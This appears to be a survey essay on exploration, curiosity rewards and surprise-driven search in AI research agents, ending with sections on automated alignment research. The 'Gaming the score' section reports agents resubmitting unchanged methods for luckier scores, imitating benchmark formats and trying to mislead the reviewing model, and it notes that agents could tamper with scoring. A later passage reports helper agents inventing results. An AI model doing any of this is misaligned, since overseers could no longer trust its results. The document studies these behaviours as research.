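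The hypotheses also did more to raise the correct outcome's predicted probability than to help the Statistician choose it. Without hypotheses, the Statistician's top three predictions never included the correct result of growing a plant. With hypotheses from the prediction-error version, they included it 74% of the time, but they included the correct result of growing a small herbivore only 2% of the time. For picking up a single object, the rate fell from 100% without hypotheses to 67% with them.

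So Amayuelas and colleagues' example of a curious agent works best with the reward that the noisy-TV problem affects. The agent also relies on the small network, rather than its language model, to choose the experiments, using a symbolic description of the game.

Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to measure learning progress. The usual method needs further training after each observation. A model that learns from its context updates its predictions immediately, so they kept such a model frozen and used it to reward a separate network that chose the actions. The reward for an observation is how much it helps the frozen model predict everything that comes later:

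reward = sum over later observations of [log P(observation | full history) − log P(observation | history without the one being scored)]

They tested this on estimating an unknown function, on the code-breaking game Mastermind, and on working out how potions transform stones. Without noise, rewarding surprisal worked about as well in Mastermind as training directly for the task. They then made the feedback partly random for any Mastermind guess containing one particular colour. Agents trained on surprisal now did worse than agents that guessed at random, while agents trained on learning progress still did well. In the function task, some regions gave noisier measurements than others. The surprisal-trained agent learned to measure in the noisy regions, and its knowledge of the function got worse as its reward went up.

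The method works on these tasks because the result of an action depends on the hidden rule but not on the agent's earlier actions. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when earlier states affect later ones and outcomes are partly random, no reward based on a finite number of the frozen model's predictions can match information gain in every environment.

For example, suppose the agent knows every room in a maze, including one with a trapdoor that drops it into another room at random. Seeing where it has landed helps it predict what it will see next, so it earns a reward for every fall, even though it has nothing left to learn about the maze.

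Research agents are often in this position, because editing a file or using up a sample changes what happens next. Starting each experiment from a clean copy would bring them closer to the case where the method works. The method also requires accurate probabilities. Elmoznino and colleagues used small models trained for each task. They note that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, as Igoe and colleagues found in biology.

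### Rewarding unusual answers and repeated attempts

Models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning often settle too early on one way of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a bonus for solutions that the model itself found improbable:

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the solution. If r is the ordinary reward for correctness, the full reward is

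r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

The constants α and κ scale and cap the bonus, so that an unusual wrong answer still scores below a correct one. The weight ω decreases during training.

The bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 48.2% to 50.6% across four sets of mathematics problems. Scores rose by 2.5 percentage points on each of the two sets from the AIME competition, or less than one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. If ω stayed constant, the average did not improve. The most effective schedule kept the bonus high early in training and then removed it abruptly.

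The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, which could matter more for research. In ordinary training, this difference was present early on but gradually vanished, a change Dai and colleagues call "calibration collapse". It lasted with the bonus because confident wrong answers earned less reward than hesitant ones.

Amayuelas and colleagues are right that this bonus rewards surprising output rather than surprising results. It might lead a research agent to propose stranger hypotheses, but it gives the agent no reason to look more closely at a strange measurement. Their criticism applies less well to a second bonus in the same work, which they do not discuss, because that bonus depends on predictions of how an outside checker will respond. Partway through a solution, several networks predict the eventual reward, and the model gets a larger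 bonus where they disagree. With 16 networks, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

Another approach is to reward exploration only if it pays off later. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and started again with the reflection in its context. The reward for an action combines the return from the current attempt, g⁽ⁿ⁾, with discounted returns from the later ones:

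G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ γ^(m−n) × g⁽ᵐ⁾, for every later attempt m

With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, an action in a failed first attempt receives a reward of about 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds and about 0.36 if only the third does. Ordinary training would give that action no reward. The agent can therefore learn to use its first attempt to explore.

The table compares this method with the best ordinary reinforcement learning. Both used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and the same number of training attempts.

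| Task | Ordinary training: first attempt | Within three attempts | Meta-reinforcement learning: first attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

After ordinary training, extra attempts hardly helped, because the agent tended to do the same thing again. The new method produced more varied attempts, but it had fewer immediate successes on two of the three tasks. It also took about twice as long to train.

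Agents that carried only their written reflections from one attempt to the next did better than agents that also kept the full record of earlier attempts, scoring 80.5% against 74.4% in MineSweeper.

This is also the clearest reply to the argument from fixed weights. Training shaped the weights, but they did not change during the three attempts, and the agent still explored, drew conclusions and acted on them. However, in these tasks the agent restarts from the same position and receives a signal when it succeeds, whereas a researcher often has no way to restart and no such signal.

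### Exploring before the task begins

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, separated exploration from the task completely. They placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no goal except to gather useful information in up to 100 steps. For each world, they had a list of M checkpoints, such as places, objects and things an object can do. The agent's score is the share it discovers:

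coverage = (number of checkpoints found) / M

The agent then summarised what it had learned, and a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, used the summary while attempting tasks in the same world.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in the fixed model's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
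| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks made both small models explore less. Poor exploration was worse than none because it gave the model that received the summary incomplete or misleading information. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) covered most of each world without extra training, so the problem may be much smaller in the best current models.

Ye and colleagues then trained the small models on a mixture of five parts task to one part exploration, with coverage as the reward for exploration. After this mixed training, Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 77.2% when it started tasks immediately and 79.5% when it explored first. After training on tasks alone, the rates were 73.9% and 73.5%. The mixed training therefore helped even when the agent did not explore first.

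Records of failed attempts suggest why. After training on tasks alone, the agent repeated its previous actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. With the mixed training, the repetition rate fell to 24.9% and the recovery rate rose to 20.1%.

These results partly answer a question that Engländer and colleagues left open when all their attempts to train environmental curiosity by imitation failed. Rewarding exploration directly changes how models behave. But the reward requires a list of what there is to find, which nobody has for an unsolved research problem. An agent can also reach every checkpoint without noticing that something it found contradicts what it believed.

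### Whether a single score teaches agents to discard anomalies

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the problem is training towards any single, fixed score. A scientist's objectives change as results come in, so the right reward changes too. An agent trained on a fixed score will probably discard an anomalous result when it should use it to reconsider its objectives.

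Their example is the search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions well enough for use in batteries. Suppose a system is rewarded when simulation and experiment agree, and one material conducts far worse in the laboratory than in the simulation. The system might drop the material to keep its reward high. A scientist would ask whether the simulation had left something out, such as resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains, and might improve it.

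Bisht and colleagues argue this but did not measure it. They cite figures from Ríos-García and colleagues on how seldom agents revise their hypotheses, but that study did not compare agents trained on different rewards. The agents might seldom revise for other reasons, such as a shortage of failed experiments in their training text, which Bisht and colleagues also consider a problem.

*Look Before You Leap* found that training on tasks reduced coverage, and the work on meta-reinforcement learning found that it reduced the variety of attempts. These findings are the closest experimental evidence available and fit the argument, but neither study planted an anomaly to see how the agent would respond.

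The argument is also wrong to blame the score for being a single number. Coverage and expected information gain are single numbers too, and an agent can maximise either by exploring. The relevant feature is whether the agent can earn a high score without resolving the anomaly. In *Agon*, the robotics system's policy never touched the target. A reward for touching it would have given the system a strong reason to find out why, while a reward for episodes that complete normally would have given it no reason to investigate.

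An agent has the strongest incentive to ignore an anomaly when investigating it could lower the agent's score. For example, an agent might notice that its excellent benchmark result comes from test questions that leaked into the training data. If that result determines its reward, investigating can only lower the reward. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving one extra credit for every real fault it reports, and then planting faults that inflate the score. If the argument is right, the copy without the extra credit should investigate fewer of them.

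### What carries over to new settings

Learning to explore one environment has helped agents in similar ones. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using only a curiosity reward, and it then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch. Another of their agents learned to walk along corridors in the game Doom and could still do so on a new map with different wall textures.

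Language models show similar gains. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of household chore and tested them on two others. Agents trained with meta-reinforcement learning scored 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% on finding and placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. They also did better on harder puzzles, by about 10 percentage points in Sokoban with the most boxes and about 5 in MineSweeper with the most mines. Ye and colleagues changed their household environment by moving objects, adding distracting ones and altering what an action required. The agent trained only on tasks did much worse after these changes, while performance fell least for the agent that had been trained to explore and did so before attempting the task.

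WorldLLM's hypotheses transferred poorly to new wording. When Levy and colleagues changed only the wording of the game's observations, the correct result was never among the top three predictions for growing anything, the same as with no hypotheses. Many of the hypotheses contained examples in the old wording instead of general rules. A version of the model that they fine-tuned on the same events kept some of its ability, scoring 67% on large herbivores but only 7% on plants. The study used a very small language model, and a stronger one might have written more general hypotheses.

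All of these transfers are between versions of the same game or closely related tasks. None of the studies tested whether an agent that learned to explore in games would explore better in research, or whether it would be more likely to follow up a result that contradicted its beliefs. Researchers could use existing tests to check this. They could run the models from *Look Before You Leap* through solution injection or LongChang, before and after exploration training, and see whether the trained models investigate more things they were not looking for.

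## Choosing which questions to ask

An agent can choose its tests perfectly and still be working on a question that isn't worth answering, because expected information gain measures only how much the agent would learn. Suppose an agent thinks a data file is equally likely to have an odd or an even number of rows, and that a drug is equally likely to shorten hospital stays or not. Settling either question provides 1 bit of information, so both score the same, even though the drug question matters more.

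Ranking questions requires knowing what their answers will be used for. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it knew the answer first. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a hospital would save £1 million by buying it if it works but will not buy it without a trial. A conclusive trial is then worth £500,000 to the hospital. Counting the rows in a dataset is worth nothing if no decision depends on the count. But this method needs an estimate of what is at stake, like the £1 million, and in basic research there is often no known decision on which to base one. Roentgen, for example, could not have listed in 1895 the decisions that would depend on why his screen was glowing.

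### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

One response is to let the agent pursue whatever changes its beliefs most. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a system that receives a data set and a budget, usually 500 hypotheses, but no research question. It handles each hypothesis in these steps:

1. A language model proposes an analysis of the data and states a hypothesis about the result.
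2. The program asks the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any result. With GPT-4o, it asks 30 times.
3. The model writes and runs the code, interprets the output, and checks that the analysis followed the plan.
4. The program shows the model the result and asks the same question another 30 times.

The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the share of "true" answers serves as an estimate of its belief. If k₁ of the first n answers and k₂ of the second n are "true", then

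prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, here the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). If 6 of the first 30 answers are "true", the prior is Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 0.22. If 27 of the second 30 are "true", the posterior is Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 0.55.

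In the original version, a result counted as surprising if the mean crossed 0.5 or moved to or from exactly 0.5.

| "True" answers before the result | "True" answers after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Counted as surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.45 | No |
| 15 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Yes |

The rule could therefore miss a large change of belief and count a trivial one. In February 2026 the developers replaced it with a reward that grows with the change in the mean. They also let the model choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that moderately believes a hypothesis will answer "true" too often if the only other option is "false".

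The program calculates the posterior because the model gave new evidence too much weight when it updated its own beliefs. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96. After it read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, close to what would be expected with no prior belief. Combining both rounds of answers gave 0.74. Zhang and Li found the opposite problem in biology, where agents often kept the textbook answer when their data contradicted it.

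The calculation arbitrarily assumes that the two rounds deserve equal weight. If the model answers "true" equally often after a study of 80 patients and a study of 80,000, both studies change its belief by the same amount. A newer setting lets researchers choose the weight.

### Letting surprise steer the search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To extend a branch, the model reads the experiments and results along it and proposes a hypothesis that builds on them. The program chooses where to go next by scoring each branch:

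score = surprises / visits + C × √(2 × ln(visits to parent) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, the second favours branches the program has rarely tried, and C sets the balance between them. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use the same general method, Monte Carlo tree search.

Suppose the program has visited the parent 50 times, branch A 20 times with 8 surprises, and branch B 4 times with 1 surprise. If C is 1, A scores 0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03 and B scores 0.25 + 1.40 = 1.65, so the program tries B. If B keeps producing one surprise in every four visits, its score will fall below A's after about ten more visits, and the program will return to A.

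Agarwal and colleagues tested this search on 21 data sets from fields such as economics, biology and behavioural science. With GPT-4o, it found 5–29% more surprising results than simpler methods, such as generating every hypothesis independently or always extending the most successful branch, and it came first on 17 of them. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, always extending the most successful branch did as well as this search.

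These comparisons show how well the search finds what surprises the model, which is also what the search rewards. To test whether the results surprised people too, the researchers had each hypothesis rated by three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject. They compared AutoDiscovery with versions that asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used its answers as the reward.

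| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Average interest (0 to 1) | Average usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interested | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says the hypothesis is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two thirds of the findings that AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising also surprised human raters. Measuring how the model's answers changed predicted this far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruited them online by degree rather than by knowledge of the topic, so specialists might have found fewer of the results surprising. The raters also typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

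The other two columns, interest and usefulness, matter more for choosing questions. People rated AutoDiscovery's hypotheses no higher on either than those from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues infer that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. But the ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that surprising results are no more likely than others to be worth having.

The researchers chose surprise partly because Shi and Evans had found in 2023 that surprising research tends to have more impact. That finding concerns research that scientists had already thought worth doing, so it doesn't follow that an unexpected correlation between two arbitrary columns of a data set will have any impact.

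### What scientists have done with it

In July 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released prototype code for AutoDiscovery, which Majumder and Agarwal (2025) introduced in *AutoDS*. Ai2 opened a hosted version to scientists in February 2026. By the end of May, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in fields from oncology to music cognition, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

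In one of Ai2's examples, the system analyzed a data set of breast cancer mutations and found that patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had fewer TP53 mutations than expected by chance. The model's mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Because it started at 0.50, the model had no prediction for the result to contradict, so the surprise reflected a lack of information rather than an anomaly.

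*Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, by Majumder, Linak and colleagues, is the most detailed report of scientific use. The team first ran the system without guidance on records of 1,097 breast cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public data set. It tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each. The evidence made 27 more believable, but the team judged none clinically useful.

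An oncologist then spent about four hours writing notes of at most 47 words on each of these findings. The team gave the notes to the system and had it test 500 more hypotheses. They looked closely at the 13 with the largest increases in belief and set aside the top two, which were notable but suggested no immediate action. The third was that invasive lobular tumours express two immune checkpoint genes more strongly than ductal tumours, which are more common. These genes help tumours suppress immune attack, and some cancer drugs target them. Researchers had regarded lobular cancer as unresponsive to such drugs and left it out of several trials.

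The pattern also appeared in a second data set of 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours, but the difference was small (median PDCD1 expression of 5.54 and 5.48, p = 0.034). The team then examined tissue and found more immune cells carrying the relevant protein in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue. But this comparison can't show that lobular tumours have more of these cells than ductal ones. Earlier studies had also pointed to a stronger immune response in lobular cancer, so the finding was less new to researchers than to the model.

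The notes may well be why the second run succeeded, but that run also tested five times as many hypotheses, so the study can't show how much the notes helped. Ai2 (2026) announced the result without mentioning the failed first run, and said that Providence Swedish Cancer Institute would install the system to analyse its own data.

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes mixed results from students at the University of Washington. One group studying lithium batteries got a promising lead suggesting that routine tests of a battery's health may wear it out. The evidence was a correlation, so the group would need a controlled experiment to confirm the effect. Another group gave the system 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of its hypotheses were illogical and none were worth pursuing. The group blamed the simulated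 data, since the system judges surprise against expectations about the real world. The system produced about 15 possible leads from real reactor measurements.

### How surprise can mislead the search

A mistake in the analysis can also produce a surprise. If the code reverses the sign of a variable, a well-known relationship will seem to run backwards, and the search will reward the result. Agarwal and colleagues had two annotators check 175 experiments on one data set, and the annotators judged that the code faithfully implemented 98% of them. But errors will be more common among the surprises than among experiments as a whole. Suppose that 2% of experiments contain an error that always yields a surprising result, and that 10% of sound experiments are surprising. About 17% of the surprises will then be errors. The search will run extra experiments near them, and these may repeat the mistake.

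The original system could also count the same thing as surprising many times, because it asked for the model's prior belief without showing the model what the search had already found. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed a sample of the system's surprises and judged that earlier findings had already provided relevant evidence for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

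The researchers then let the model read the 25 most similar earlier results before it gave its prior. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53. But when they used this stricter measure as the search's reward, the search found no more genuine surprises than before. This may be because the reward arrives only after the program has used part of its budget on the experiment.

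Discarding weak candidates in advance worked better. The new version skips near-duplicates and favours hypotheses unlike those already tested. It also skips any hypothesis if reading the earlier results moves the model's belief by more than 0.2, since the model can then probably predict the outcome. Together these changes produced about 31% more surprises by the stricter measure.

The last filter has a drawback for an agent meant to notice anomalies. If earlier results have given the model a firm new expectation, the filter discards the test that could show that expectation to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting in light of stronger or conflicting evidence.

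They also warn that the measured beliefs depend on the prompt's wording and on how well the model expresses uncertainty. Two teams could therefore give AutoDiscovery the same data and get different lists of surprises.

People also still choose the data, as Amayuelas and colleagues point out. AutoDiscovery can investigate any question that can be answered from a table's columns, but it cannot decide that the important variable is missing and measure it.

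### Significant or well-supported, but trivial

Other systems also fail to distinguish what the data show from what is worth knowing. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an agent that analyses data and reads literature to pursue a scientist's goal. Only 57% of the agent's interpretive statements were accurate, probably because it tended to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

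In a large data set, a relationship can be statistically significant but very weak. With 100,000 records, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.002, although one variable explains only 0.01% of the variation in the other. An agent that ranked findings by p-value would rank this correlation above many stronger relationships found in smaller samples.

An average Kosmos report contains three or four lines of discovery with 25 claims each, and specialists have to work out which of these 75 to 100 claims matter. No automated method can yet do this reliably. *Kosmos* notes that separate runs may not make the same discoveries.

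*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of the system's hypotheses in radiation biology. The hypothesis that the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation was well supported, though CDO1 was not an obvious candidate. Another, that a set of 12 genes predicts an outcome, showed a modest effect but fell short of the threshold for a discovery. The study recommends comparing such findings with a null model, because an agent may present a signal found throughout the data as a specific discovery.

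In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) took 40 data sets from existing tests, removed the questions, and had agents report whatever claims they thought worth making. A language model gave each claim two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the evidence supported it and one for how much it added to a basic first analysis. A claim counted as high quality if it scored at least 4 on both.

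Their own system, StatefulDiscovery, keeps a written record of observed patterns, hypotheses, evidence and open questions. For each pattern, it considers rival explanations and checks whether the pattern is an artefact. Like KEKADA, it records a predicted effect before each analysis and can turn a result that differs from the prediction into a new line of inquiry. The comparison included a plain agent and two evolutionary search systems. OpenEvolve repeatedly alters a program to raise its score, and SAGA also revises its scoring objectives.

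| System | Claims | Average support | Average value | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 351 | 4.78 | 1.44 | 16 (4.6%) |
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 3.70 | 2.59 | 36 (9.3%) |
| Plain agent | 381 | 4.22 | 2.47 | 47 (12.3%) |
| SAGA | 250 | 3.80 | 2.66 | 52 (20.8%) |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 3.76 | 3.09 | 64 (24.5%) |

OpenEvolve's claims were the best supported but the least valuable. About a fifth of them only described which data were available or how the files were formatted. Such claims are easy to support, but hardly anyone would want to know them.

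AutoDiscovery produced fewer high-quality claims than the plain agent, but the test didn't suit it. Each system could run code only 40 times per data set, whereas AutoDiscovery's search normally uses 500 hypotheses to learn which branches are promising.

The written record seems to help mainly by keeping claims within the evidence. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the average value rose slightly, but support fell from 3.76 to 3.11 and the number of high-quality claims dropped from 64 to 24. Two human annotators broadly agreed with the judge's scores. However, "value" meant adding an explanation or structure that a first analysis lacks, so a claim could score 5 and still be of no use to anyone in the field.

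*Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) starts from observations instead of a table of variables. It introduces SciLink, a group of agents that examine microscope and spectral images for unexpected features and connect them with theory. The motivation is that many important discoveries began with an observation nobody was looking for. For example, a microscopy experiment revealed tiny regions of paired electrons, which helped physicists understand certain superconductors. But seeing why those regions mattered required knowledge of the open problems in superconductivity, which a search for unusual features alone cannot supply.

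### Asking a model what is interesting

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider important, so a developer could ask one which question to pursue. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune used this idea to choose training tasks for agents in simulated worlds. An agent rewarded only for learning progress might learn to collect two logs, then three, then four, because each task is new and learnable. OMNI therefore asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and trains the agent on tasks that are both interesting and learnable. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, doesn't need a fixed list of tasks because the model invents them and writes the code for their simulated worlds.

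This method addresses a weakness that surprise and learning progress share, because a model can correctly rate counting rows or collecting a fourth log as pointless. But its ratings may reproduce prevailing opinion. A model trained only on chemistry written before 1774 would presumably rate questions about phlogiston as highly interesting, because chemists of the time did.

AutoDiscovery's human study fits this worry. When the search rewarded hypotheses that the model called interesting, only 15% of the resulting hypotheses surprised people, and people found them no more interesting than hypotheses from the other searches. But the study used an older model and simple yes-or-no questions. A current model that could read the relevant literature and compare several proposals might judge better.

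Scientists also disagree about what is interesting. Agarwal and colleagues cite decades of research in which peer reviewers often disagreed about the same paper or grant application. A model that learned the average verdict would favour questions most reviewers like, and could pass over one that a single specialist had good reason to defend.

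## Automated AI research and alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to find out when they don't. Part of the work is fixing known faults, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Another part is discovering faults that nobody has thought to test for, which depends much more on noticing anomalies.

A well-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans.

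The team came across this while studying whether models can describe habits they pick up in fine-tuning. A model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment with human values surprisingly low. The researchers followed up with open-ended questions, then trained other models for comparison. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples requested it for a security class. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code itself was enough to explain the effect.

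An agent could easily have recorded the low rating and moved on, since the original project was about something else. The team also could not have relied on a benchmark for emergent misalignment, because nobody knew it existed.

### Reducing failures that already have a benchmark

Agents do well at alignment research when they can measure their success with a score. In spring 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a way to help alignment research keep up with AI progress.

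The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

In *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, Jengar (2026) reports that AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, while human researchers recovered 23%. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong one would get 80% after that training, the agents' result would mean a score of about 79% and the humans' about 65%. The human researchers spent seven days on the problem. The agents took five, and their 800 hours of combined work cost $18,000. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

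Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The models they set out to fix were small, with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

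1. The agent reads a survey of earlier methods and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper, which it cannot change once it has seen the result.
3. Another model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result for all five agents to see.

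For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then takes the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 20% on a third scores 50%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, it scores zero. The program also rejects any method that clearly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

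The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For every failure, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score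 would be about 5 points too high.

Human guidance did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

One early experiment came closer to what an AI company might do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a somewhat more capable model, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on the best data set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

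### Gaming the score

Some agents tried to cheat. A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. (Some cases fell into more than one category.)

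Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as the best method for its failure. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with scoring or select favourable runs.

### What the benchmark had already decided

In both experiments, people chose the question and wrote the test used to judge the answers, so the agents could do very well without noticing anything except their scores.

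The agents also did not need to explore widely to improve their scores. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. The variety of ideas declined slightly over a typical run while scores kept rising. When the researchers had a judge reject unoriginal proposals, the agents produced more novel methods that scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In open-ended audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

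This design could miss a side effect like emergent misalignment. The agents fine-tuned many models on narrow sets of data, much as Betley's team had. In the main experiments, they received feedback only on the failure they were working on and the three general abilities. If training a model to disagree with users had also made it hostile to them, the agent might have received an excellent score and had no reason to look further.

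Chen and colleagues recognise that fixing one failure can worsen another. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten failures, but this check doesn't cover failures outside those ten. They list unknown failures first among the ways automated alignment training could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. They propose, among other remedies, a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation, though someone would still have to notice those examples.

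### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had no score to improve. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the results. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

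The lower-scoring paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, which can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a way to detect this using signals from inside the model. It tried and ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no internal signal could do better than methods that work on any model.

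Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", although his own experience suggested that the agent was right about the signals it had tested. An AI reviewer had already told the agent that six failures don't rule out every other signal.

The agent did investigate one anomaly on this project. When it repeated its experiments on a second model, the results seemed to reverse its conclusion, so it checked the statistics and found an error. This was good practice, but the agent should have been just as suspicious of results that supported its conclusion. It had also dropped its early ideas after they failed tests on small or artificial data sets, but such failures may reflect problems with the tests more than with the ideas.

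The other paper was about whether researchers can control a model's personality by changing its weights in particular directions. Here the agent trained a model on the style of misaligned answers, and the model adopted the style without becoming broadly misaligned. David Africa, one of the original authors, thought this might be significant because research on emergent misalignment would lead people to expect otherwise.

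But he also criticised the agent's training data as small and poorly justified. He thought this was largely why the agent had failed to produce emergent misalignment, which is hard to elicit even in good conditions. So the surprising result could be a discovery about style or just a weak experiment. An investigator could find out by producing emergent misalignment with the full training data, then retraining with the harmful content removed and the style kept. If the misalignment disappeared, the harmful content probably caused it.

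Neither agent rethought its project when its results were poor. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

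The agents were fairly honest, however. The researchers found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper more convincing. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five.

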